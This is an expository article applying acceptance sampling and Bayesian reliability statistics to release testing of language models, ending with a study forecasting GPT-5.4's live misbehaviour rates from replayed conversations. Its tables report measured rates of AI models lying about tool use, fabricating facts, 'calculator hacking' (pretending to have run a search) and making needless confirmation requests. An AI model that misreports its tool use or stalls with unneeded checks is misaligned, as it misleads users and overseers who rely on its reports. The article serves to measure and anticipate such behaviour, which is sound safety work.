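| 50% | 51% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 14% | 32% | 0.3% |

The second column is assurance in Wilson and Farrow's sense. The classical risks are 2.6% and 5% in every row. If most of a lab's candidates are good, it can trust a pass, but about one in ten of the versions it holds back are good. If most are bad, it can trust a failure, but nearly a third of the versions it releases are bad.

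These probabilities also give the assurance for the next batch. A good version has about a 90% chance of answering 10,000 queries without a harmful response, and a bad one has a 37% chance. The assurance for a version that has passed is therefore about 90% in the first row and only 74% in the last.

### Separate priors for the producer and the buyer

A lab that reports a posterior risk has to say whose prior it used. Its staff may think one candidate in five is bad, while a regulator that has watched earlier releases go wrong may suspect nine in ten. After the same pass, the posterior risk is 1.3% under the lab's prior and 32% under the regulator's.

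Wilson and Farrow recommend using two priors. The design prior, used to choose the size of the test, should express the producer's beliefs, because the producer bears the consequences of a failed test. The analysis prior, used to judge whether the product has passed, can express the buyer's beliefs or be deliberately sceptical. In the generator example, their sceptical prior gave only a 5% chance that the generator met its target. With that prior, 279 tests were needed for an even chance of passing, compared with 227 with an ordinary hypothesis test.

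Lindley and Singpurwalla (1991), in *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries*, studied how much testing a manufacturer should do in a similar situation, where it offers to run an agreed test in the hope of changing a consumer's decision. Suppose the two harm rates are those used above and neither side will accept a posterior buyer's risk above 5%. The lab's staff, who begin at 20%, need to see 17,312 clean queries, and the regulator, who begins at 90%, needs 57,127. As in Wald's sequential test, each harmful response adds about 25,580 to either number. A version with a harm rate of p0 has a 56% chance of getting through the regulator's test without a harmful response, and the lab can compare that chance with the cost of the test before making an offer.

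A favourable prior can thus replace a large amount of testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which assesses ways to shorten road tests of automated cars, concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify any reduction in driving. Only the evidence behind the prior can justify one. A lab that begins at 20% because its staff feel optimistic has no evidence to justify omitting 40,000 queries.

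### Stating only part of a prior

Nobody has enough evidence to give a probability to every possible harm rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, a method that does not require all these probabilities. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 75% sure that the harm rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief, and the assessor reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives.

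Suppose the claim is that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the version has just passed the test with 29,956 clean queries. The worst prior puts the 75% at 1 in 100,000, the good rate least likely to produce a clean test, and the other 25% at 1 in 10,000, the bad rate most likely to produce one. This is the two-point prior in the last table, which was a convenient simplification but is also the worst case for this claim. A version at the good rate passes the test with probability 0.741 and one at the bad rate with probability 0.05, so the confidence in the claim is 0.75 × 0.741/(0.75 × 0.741 + 0.25 × 0.05), or 97.8%. Every other prior that agrees with the assessor's statement gives at least this much confidence.

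The worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the worst case for claims about future runs. They compared an assessor who holds a full uniform prior with one who states only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000.

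| Future runs (m) | Required chance that all succeed | Clean runs needed, uniform prior | Clean runs needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 99.0% | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 500 | 90.2% | 4,602 | 49,322 |
| 1,000 | 82.2% | 4,602 | 51,882 |

The third column follows from the formula (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The test in the last column is about ten times as long because it relies on three stated probabilities instead of a complete curve. For 46 future runs, the worst prior puts 99.99% of its weight on a failure rate of about 2.4 in 10,000. A much higher rate would almost never produce such a long clean record, and a much lower one would rarely cause a failure in the next 46 runs. The uniform prior allows a much shorter test largely because of the shape of its curve, for which nobody had any evidence.

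The method can also give results that look absurd. If an assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges, one of which begins at zero, a single failure cuts the worst-case chance of future success to zero, and no number of successes can raise it again. This happens because the failure rules out a rate of exactly zero, and all the remaining weight in the worst prior can then shift towards a rate of 1. Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs allow. In practice, the assessor needs evidence that the failure rate is both very low and above zero. Salako and Muhammad also give a version of the problem that allows a stated number of future failures, which would suit a release specification for minor harms.

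The amount of detail in the test records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad consider a car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. Records that only count failures do not show which kind occurred. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A lab that counts harmful responses without recording their type is missing the same kind of information.

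If a lab can't get enough assurance about a long clean batch, it can release the model in stages and keep the next batch small. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for automated cars called confidence bootstrapping, in which each period of safe driving supports a claim about a limited period to come. Under the uniform prior, a lab with n clean queries could always open the model to the next n/19 with 95% assurance. But starting from 29,956 clean queries, it would take about 171 clean stages to reach a batch of ten million. By the same formula, the chance of getting through all of them without a harmful response is about 1 in 6,300. Staging limits the damage done before the lab can react, but it doesn't make a long clean record more likely.

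### When a clean record stops reassuring

All of these calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, asked how much a little doubt about this assumption matters. They used a model with two parameters, the failure rate and the probability that one failure immediately follows another. The tests are independent if the two are equal, while failures and successes come in clusters if the second is higher. At the extreme, every result repeats the first, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

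In the earlier example, the assessor is still 75% sure that the harm rate is at most 1 in 100,000, but now also allows a 1% chance that the results are positively correlated. The worst case puts this 1% at the extreme, on a version with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Clean queries | Confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, independent tests | The same, with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 29,956 | 97.8% | 96.2% |
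| 54,000 | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 78.9% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The confidence peaks at about 54,000 queries and then falls, even though no harmful response has occurred. A version with a rate of 1 in 100,000 should produce about ten harmful responses in a million queries. Even this good version is so unlikely to produce none that a faulty test becomes the better explanation. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall for three assessors with different continuous priors. They proved that the conservative confidence eventually falls towards zero whenever the assessor assigns any probability to positive correlation. Doubts about negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, made no visible difference.

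Confidence collapses in the table partly because the worst case puts all the favourable belief at a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. Someone who saw a million clean responses would also consider that the model might be much better than that. If the assessor can justify a 10% chance that the harm rate is at most 1 in 10 million, the worst-case confidence after a million clean queries is 90% instead of 0.3%. Confidence still falls eventually, but only after many millions of queries.

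*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers other ways to avoid this problem. If the software may contain no faults at all, as a simple nuclear protection system might, clean tests never reduce confidence, though confidence levels off below certainty. With a 70% chance of no faults and a 1% doubt about correlation, the limit is 98.6%. The paper rules out the possibility of fault-free software for automated driving, which depends on imperfect machine learning, and the same applies to a language model.

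A few failures can help, because a failure among many successes proves that the results do not simply repeat. Confidence can then grow towards certainty again if enough successes follow. But each extra failure makes the required test much longer, and a strong initial belief in correlation can keep the worst-case confidence at zero permanently. Even a small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the conclusion from a test of moderate length. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean tests supported 99% confidence in a failure rate below 4.7 in 100,000 when the tests were certain to be independent. With a 0.35% chance of positive correlation, the same results supported 99% confidence only in a rate below 1 in 10.

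For a language model, the most plausible source of correlation is the test itself. The lab samples each response separately from fixed weights, so a harmless answer to one query does not cause a harmless answer to the next. But a single mistake in the test can affect every result. Salako and Zhao mention test inputs that are all too easy, a generator that never produces the inputs on which the software fails, and an oracle (here, the grader) that misses failures. Collecting more harmless results from the same faulty test cannot expose any of these problems. A lab could check the grader with much less work by adding responses that its staff know to be harmful and seeing whether the grader flags them.

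## Whether a model version is a lot or a process

The assurance formulas treated a model version as a process, a source that keeps producing responses at one long-run harm rate. Factory sampling plans are used to judge a lot, whose items already exist when the inspector arrives. With enough time, an inspector could test every lamp in a lot of 1,000 and know exactly how many are defective. A model version is a single design that generates a response whenever someone sends a query, so it has no existing stock of responses to test.

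### What the population is

A sample gives information about a larger set, called the population, and a release test has several candidates for it. One is the model's weights, but they are a single object, identical on every server, so testing a thousand copies shows no more than testing one. Another is all the model's future responses, none of which exists yet. A month of traffic looks more like a lot because it has a definite size, but a lab can draw a random sample from the whole month only after it ends.

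In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) called this kind of difference vital to both designing and interpreting a study. In an enumerative study, people will act on the material they sampled, as when a buyer tests samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. In an analytic study, they will act on whatever produced the material, to get better results in future, as when a farmer compares two varieties of wheat. Deming tells them apart by asking whether a 100% sample would answer the question. Assaying all the ore would settle its value, apart from errors in the assay, but weighing the whole harvest from this year's wheat trial would still leave next year's crop uncertain.

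By this criterion, counting the harmful responses in last month's logs is enumerative, and deciding whether to release a model is analytic. Deming added that sampling can reduce the error in an enumerative study to any desired level, but that nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic one. If he is right, α and β are the full risks of a release decision only if future use resembles the test.

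This objection is weaker for a model than for wheat or a machine that wears out. With fixed weights and settings, a version will respond to a given query next year with the same probabilities as today. Most of what can change is outside the version, chiefly the queries people send. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming wrote that a process has an identity only when it is in statistical control, meaning its results vary randomly around a stable level. Factories reach that state by finding and removing special causes of variation one at a time. Freezing the weights gives a lab part of that stability without that work, but the lab doesn't control what users send.

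### A curve for lots and a curve for processes

The choice of population determines which probability distribution the test uses. *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (Puntel, 1995), a thesis on parts for car air conditioners, describes two types of operating characteristic curve. The Type A curve is for an isolated lot with a fixed number of defective items. Each item the inspector removes changes the mix of those left, so the number of defective items in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution. The Type B curve is for a process that could go on producing indefinitely. One item has no effect on the next, so the number of defective items in the sample follows the binomial distribution.

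The table applies both curves to the earlier plan, which tests 60 items and allows one defect:

| What the sample comes from | Chance of passing at 1% defective | Chance of passing at 5% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Lot of 100 | 100% | 8.2% |
| Lot of 1,000 | 88.3% | 18.3% |
| Lot of 10,000 | 87.9% | 19.1% |
| Process | 87.9% | 19.2% |

The plan is best at telling good lots from bad ones when the lot has 100 items, because the sample covers more than half of them. At 1% defective, that lot has only one bad item, so the plan can't reject it. For a lot of 10,000 items, the two curves are almost the same.

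The Type B curve is the right one for a release test. The Type A curve assumes a random draw from a finite set, and test responses are not drawn from a set that also contains the responses users will receive. A lab that samples 30,000 responses from last month's logs does meet that assumption, but if the logs contain 300 million responses, the choice of curve makes no visible difference to the result. The log sample supports a claim about last month, and extending that claim to next month requires a further assumption about the queries.

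### Mood's result

Treating the version as a process leads to an awkward result, which Alexander Mood published in 1943. Suppose a stable process with a known defect rate p produces a lot of N items. An inspector tests n of them and finds r defective, and s of the remaining N − n are also defective. Mood showed that r and s are independent, so the test gives no information about the untested items.

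Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response*, sets out the algebra, which in short form goes like this:

1. The whole lot contains X = r + s defective items. Because the process is stable, X follows the binomial distribution, with probability C(N, X) · pˣ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ˣ, where the exponents are X and N − X.
2. Given X, the chance that exactly r of them fall in the sample is hypergeometric: C(X, r) · C(N − X, n − r)/C(N, n).
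3. Multiply the two. The factorials of N, X and N − X cancel, and the product separates into [C(n, r) · pʳ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ] × [C(N − n, s) · pˢ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ⁻ˢ].

The first bracket depends only on the sample and the second only on the remainder, so the numbers of defective items in the two are independent. If a process is known to produce 1% defective items and an inspector samples 60 from a lot of 1,000, the inspector should expect 9.4 defective items among the other 940, whether the sample contains none or five.

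A sample contains some information about its lot because it is part of the lot, contrary to the conclusion of the article by Allison and Ude to which Barnett was replying. A lot with five known defects has an expected total of 14.4 defects instead of 9.4, and the correlation between the defect counts in the sample and the whole lot is √(n/N), here 0.24. But if the inspector replaces the five with tested good items, the customer receives a lot whose quality is unrelated to the test result. Users of a model are in the same position, since they never receive the test responses. If a version's harm rate is already known and stable, the difference between three harmful responses in a test and none is luck, and neither result is a reason to change the decision.

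### Why a new version is still worth testing

Mood's result depends on two opposite effects cancelling exactly, as they do when the process's defect rate is known. If a lot of 1,000 contains exactly 10 defective items, each one found in the sample leaves one fewer in the remainder. If the defect rate is unknown, each one found is also evidence of a worse process, and so of more defects in the remainder.

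A new model version has an unknown defect rate. Suppose half of all processes produce 1% defective items and half produce 5%, and the inspector doesn't know which kind made this lot. Before the test, the expected number of defects in the 940 items outside the sample is 28. It falls to 12 after a clean sample of 60 and rises to 44 after a sample with three defects. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) use the same structure with a continuous prior. In their model, the sample and the remainder are independent at any given rate, so the sample is informative about the remainder only because the rate is uncertain.

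The classical plans suit this situation better than they suit a factory with a long, steady record. *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* (Hald, 1978) explains their restrictions as protection against the effects of outliers. A newly trained version could be an outlier, and the lab has limited means of knowing this before the test.

### Deming's objection to routine sampling

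Deming used Mood's result to argue that routine acceptance sampling of stable processes wastes money. He proposed instead to divide the cost of inspecting one item by the cost of letting a defective one through, and to inspect every item if the process's average defect rate is above that ratio and none if it is below.

For a deployed model, inspecting everything would mean running a filter on every response. If a filter costs $0.0001 per response and a harmful response that gets through costs $100 on average, the threshold is a harm rate of 1 in a million. A version with a known harm rate of 1 in 100,000 should then have the filter, and one with a known rate of 1 in 10 million could do without it. This assumes the filter catches every harmful response, which no real filter does.

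Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calculated how little sampling adds when the record is long. In the example, a supplier has delivered a million parts, three of them defective, and now sends 1,000 more each day. Without inspection, a day's lot has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Testing 260 parts and finding them all good raises this to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% takes 760. Nearly all of this gain comes from leaving fewer parts untested, because the results hardly raise the chance that any untested part is good. A lab that reran its release test every week on an unchanged version, with millions of graded responses already on record, would learn equally little unless it was checking whether the queries had changed.

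The objection is weaker before a first release. Puntel points out that Deming's rule requires an accurate value of p, which someone has to obtain by inspection, and that p may change. The costs are also uncertain enough for two analysts to reach opposite decisions. Baudin calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but finds the cost of a defect hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. Puntel also notes that the critics of acceptance sampling recommend control charts, which track a process over time and also rely on samples. Mood's result is compatible with sampling to find out whether a process is stable, and at what rate, which is close to what a release test does.

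### Buyer's risk after a lot has passed

Göb and colleagues calculated the risk that a lot that passed under ISO 2859-1 is worse than the acceptable rate p0. This measure resembles the posterior buyer's risk, but it counts a lot as bad if it is even slightly worse than p0, and they report it for lots that only just passed. For lots of 1,200 items, they found this risk "close to 1" under many of the standard's plans. One plan, for an acceptable rate of 1%, tests 80 items and allows two defects. By their formula, a lot that passes with exactly two defects has about a 95% chance of being worse than 1% defective under a uniform prior. Under the most favourable prior they considered, with an average of 0.3% defective, the chance is still about 62%.

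These figures are alarming partly because of the assumptions behind them. The plan is designed to pass nearly every lot with a 1% defect rate, so it inevitably passes many that are slightly worse, and under a uniform prior the expected defect rate is 50%. The figures also count a lot at 1.1% as a failure, though few buyers would notice the difference. Still, a lab that describes every passing version as having "met the 1% standard" would mislead its readers. If the sample contains no harmful responses, the chance that the lot is worse than 1% falls from 95% to 40%, which is another reason to publish the number of harmful responses along with the verdict.

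The quality of what remains after the test needs a separate calculation. Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, studied tests that use up the sample, such as germinating seeds. ISO 2859-2 aims to limit the buyer's risk to about 10% for the whole lot, including the sample, but a farmer plants only the seeds left over. No hypergeometric formula gives the classical risk for those seeds, because the number of bad ones left depends on how many the sample removed. Bernburg and Klauenberg therefore used a uniform prior to calculate the probability that the remainder is bad after a passing test.

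With a limit of 2% defective, the risk peaked at 44%, for a lot of 90 from which the inspector tests 50 items and allows no defects. One defect among the remaining 40 would be 2.5%, so all 40 must be good. The earlier formula for a clean batch gives the same risk, since the chance that 40 more items are all good after 50 good ones is 51/91, or 56%, which leaves a 44% chance of at least one defect. The problem shrinks as the remainder grows, and their plans for large lots are close to the ISO ones. The problem would therefore make almost no difference to a chatbot's release test, but it would matter for a small pilot that follows a test of similar size.

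### Faults of design

The strongest objection to the analogy is that a model's harmful responses are design faults, not manufacturing defects. Lamps from one production line differ because materials and machine settings vary, so an inspector can throw out the bad ones and keep the rest. A software fault is part of the design, so every copy has it, and it appears whenever someone supplies the input that triggers it. Better manufacturing can't remove it. Deming wrote that acceptance sampling "does not build quality that is not already there". He also noted that many recalls of cars and appliances come from design errors that no care by a production worker can overcome.

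On this view, a harm rate for a model is a category mistake. Suppose a version gives dangerous instructions every time a query contains a certain phrase, and never otherwise. Someone who knows the phrase can produce the harm at will and everyone else is safe, so a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 describes neither group.

The reply is that the randomness can come from the queries. Let w(x) be the share of query x in the stream, and e(x) its elicitation probability, the probability that the query draws a harmful response when it is sampled again. The harm rate is then an average over the stream:

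p = Σ w(x) · e(x)

For the version with the dangerous phrase, every e(x) is 0 or 1. If the phrase occurs in 1 query in 10,000, p is 1 in 10,000, and a random query has that probability of producing a harmful response. The number of harmful responses to independent random queries is therefore binomial, however the faults are distributed across queries. Engineers who state a failure probability per demand for nuclear protection software rely on the same argument.

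This reply is sound as mathematics, but it requires the test to draw its queries afresh from the stream. Compare the version above, which has a fixed fault, with one whose faults are scattered, so that every query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Both have the same harm rate. A lab collects 30,000 responses from each in one of two ways and allows no harmful response:

| How the lab collects 30,000 responses | Chance of passing, fixed fault | Chance of passing, scattered faults |
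|---|---|---|
| 30,000 random queries, one response each | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 random queries, 30 responses each | 90% | 5% |

In the second row, repeating a query gives no new information about the version with the fixed fault, so the lab has in effect tested 1,000 queries. If it reported a sample of 30,000, it would claim a buyer's risk of 5% when the actual risk was 90%.

The reply also depends on w(x) staying the same after release. If the dangerous phrase spreads online until it occurs in 1 query in 100, the harm rate rises a hundredfold even though the model's weights haven't changed. The failure rate of a lot of lamps doesn't rise when customers learn which lamps are faulty. A model version therefore behaves like a process only when combined with a particular stream of queries, and the test result applies only to that combination. Even then, the rate is an average, so two versions with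 the same p can distribute harm very differently, with one failing every user occasionally and the other failing a few users every time they ask.

### Batches of output that are real lots

AI output does sometimes form a lot in the original sense, when someone generates a finite batch and decides what to do with it before using any. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies acceptance sampling to annotation, the labelling of data for training or testing models. Annotators often work in batches, and an expert checks some of each batch before the project accepts it. The labels already exist and the expert never checks one twice, so Klie and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution.

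The choice between the binomial and hypergeometric formulas matters in small batches. Suppose a batch has 200 labels, and the project wants at most a 5% chance of accepting it if 1% of them are wrong. For a zero-failure plan, the binomial formula gives 299 checks, more than there are labels in the batch, while the hypergeometric formula gives 155. Klie and colleagues also compared acceptance sampling with the more common method of estimating the error rate to within a chosen margin, and found that acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer checks for the same guarantees. They warn that errors within one item may depend on each other. If annotators mark names in text, for instance, the expert should sample whole sentences or larger units.

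Code written by AI agents and awaiting review is another example. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* cites a study of popular open-source projects in which 61% of agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to the code) had no recorded review. It recommends treating the output of one workflow over a period, such as a week's routine updates to software libraries, as a lot. Mixing workflows would combine processes with different defect rates. If a sample of 50 changes contains three faulty ones, people should review all of the remaining 40 and audit what the workflow has recently merged. Unlike a lab with a failed model version, a team with a failed batch can inspect and repair every item, as Dodge and Romig's inspectors did.

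Mood's result applies to these lots too. If a long record showed that the workflow was stable at 2% faulty, a sample of 50 would contain three or more faulty changes about 8% of the time by chance, and the 40 unread changes would be no worse than usual. Reviewing them makes sense if the sample has raised doubts about the workflow, or if a 2% rate was too high to begin with. Even after a clean sample, there would be a 44% chance of at least one faulty change among the 40 under a uniform prior, since the numbers are the same as in Bernburg and Klauenberg's worst case.

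## Drawing test queries that represent future use

A release test needs a sample of the queries that people will send after the release. A lab can't draw those at random beforehand, so it has to use a substitute, and the accuracy of the risks it reports depends on how well that substitute represents future queries.

### What a non-random test measures

The harm rate in use is Σ w(x) · e(x), the average elicitation probability weighted by each query's share of the stream. If the lab picks its test queries in other proportions, v(x), the share of harmful responses in a long test approaches Σ v(x) · e(x), and α and β are the chances of failing or passing at that rate. If the lab could draw its queries at random from the future stream, v(x) would equal w(x), and the two rates would agree for every version, whichever queries elicited its harmful responses. With other proportions, the lab has no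 general reason to expect the rates to agree.

Even a modest mismatch between test queries and real ones can substantially raise the buyer's risk. The plan that tests 62,960 queries and allows two failures has a buyer's risk of 5% at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. If the test queries draw harmful responses only two-thirds as often as real ones, a version with that harm rate shows a rate of only 1 in 15,000 in the test and passes 21% of the time. A larger test makes this worse because it measures the wrong rate more precisely. The plan with 3.6 million queries, which can tell a rate of 1 in 12,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, would pass the same version almost every time.

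### Prompts chosen because they cause trouble

Labs usually test safety with prompts that someone wrote or selected to be difficult. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real queries that previously led its models to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how often GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to these prompts and how often it did so in ordinary ChatGPT traffic after release:

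| Type of response | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Unsafe in live traffic, per 100,000 | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Here, prompts chosen for their difficulty overstated the rates in ordinary traffic by factors ranging from 61 to 1,234, depending on the type of harm. For two other types, they produced no cases at all. A lab therefore can't estimate ordinary rates by dividing every result by the same factor.

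Williams and colleagues tried to convert the scores into live rates anyway. For each type of response, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales to the scores and live rates of three earlier versions, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's live rate. They predicted 53.9 per 100,000 for sexual content, about half the actual rate, and 0.7 for non-violent crime, where the actual rate was 11.4. Three versions provide few data points for fitting a line, and a lab that has released fewer models would have even fewer.

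Difficult prompts are still useful for testing how a model version handles situations that rarely appear in random traffic. A lab can also apply a sampling plan to these prompts, as long as it does not present the resulting failure rate as the rate in actual use.

### Replaying old conversations

A better substitute for future queries is the queries people sent to the previous version. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced a method based on this idea, called deployment simulation. It works as follows:

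1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old version. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate version write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each category and count the share of responses that fall into it. That share is the forecast.
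5. After release, run the same graders on live traffic and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. The team tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven covered disallowed or unsafe content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others covered forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. They scored forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using GPT-5 conversations for the GPT-5.1 forecasts.

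The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out temporary chats, employees, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API that other companies' software uses. The forecasts therefore cover only part of the model's use, and the rate for a law firm that uploads contracts, for example, may not match them.

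Each test covers a single response. The earlier responses in the conversation still come from the old version, so the test doesn't capture how the candidate's own mistakes would affect its later responses. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading, before and after release, so a mistake it makes consistently would not show up in the comparison.

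### How blind the GPT-5.4 forecasts were

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the team put them on public record before knowing the outcome. Williams and colleagues report that they registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release they made the replay more realistic and, on April 20, registered a second set. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until April 21, so the second set was blind to the outcome, although the team did not produce it entirely before deployment. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

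Once they had seen the results, the team found two errors. One had weakened the estimates from Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying mistake in GPT-5.2's live rate for fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting these errors strengthened both of the methods with which they compared the simulation. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if the simulation were really no better:

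| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Compared with assuming the previous version's rates | Compared with Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing the outcome | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the final p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. The evidence that simulation estimates rates better than difficult prompts do is therefore suggestive, but weaker than a p-value below 0.05 would usually indicate.

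### How accurate the forecasts were

Most forecasts were fairly close. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 times in 100,000. Across all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three versions), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation reflects large differences between categories that hold in every version, such as fabricated facts being far more common than extremism.

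The simulation also did well at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the nine categories of disallowed content that Challenging Prompts cover, there were 13 cases where the live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one version to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they drew no unsafe response from any version and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

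A lab could also do no testing at all and assume that the new version will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had no overall advantage over this assumption (p = 0.66), although it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. The first figure flatters the simulation somewhat. An assumption of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and a lab can't make that selection before release. But the assumption also can't warn anyone of a change, and the simulation sometimes did, as these results for GPT-5.4 show:

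| Behaviour (rates per 100,000 responses) | Previous version, live | Forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
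| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring method gives the most weight to common behaviours, so a few rows determine the overall comparison. The simulation gained most from its forecast about lying and lost most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Without calculator hacking, it would have scored almost the same as the assumption of no change.

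In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated responses would have caught it before that release. But for GPT-5.4, the forecast was 21 times too low. A test for this behaviour using the plan with 62,960 queries and two failures allowed would have passed GPT-5.4 about 91% of the time on replayed conversations, and practically never on live ones.

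Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by more than a factor of two, and none were too high by that much. If that pattern holds for other versions, the largest errors will mainly increase the buyer's risk.

### Errors from the replay and errors from the queries

A forecast can be wrong because the replay processes queries differently from the live service, or because people send different queries to the new version. In the formula for the harm rate, the first is an error in e(x) and the second is an error in w(x). To separate them, Williams and colleagues first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference between the result and the live rate came from the replay. They then replayed GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 using the same method, which isolated the effect of the queries.

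The replay caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software that serves live users, so that they in effect tested a slightly different version from the one OpenAI released. They have since addressed the difference.

If the replay understated harm by a factor of 2.5, the buyer's risk of the same plan would still rise from 5% to 54%. The lab could compensate by testing against a limit of 1 in 25,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 157,400 queries with two failures allowed. But if the replay was accurate, a good version with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail the stricter test 21% of the time, compared with 2.6% under the original plan.

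### Drift during a single deployment

Last month's rate may not hold next month, even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates during the earlier deployments and compared the variation within each deployment with the change between versions. The variation within a deployment was larger in the median category. The change between versions mattered more only among the categories with the largest swings.

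OpenAI caused some of this drift by updating system prompts and making other adjustments. Each change created a new version, so the weekly figures don't show how much drift remains when the version is fixed.

Drift also affects the choice of conversations to replay. The team had drawn them from a long period to cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better. But a sample from July, when schools are on holiday, contains little homework, and a lab that releases in September would want to know how the model handles it.

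### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors have no access to a lab's logs. Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish the anonymised text. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

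The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. A few large errors raise both averages above the median of 1.5. Predictions from WildChat were also right about which of two versions would behave better 63.9% of the time, significantly more often than chance. The loss of accuracy is fairly small for conversations about two years old, which fits the finding that changes in the queries mattered less than faults in the replay.

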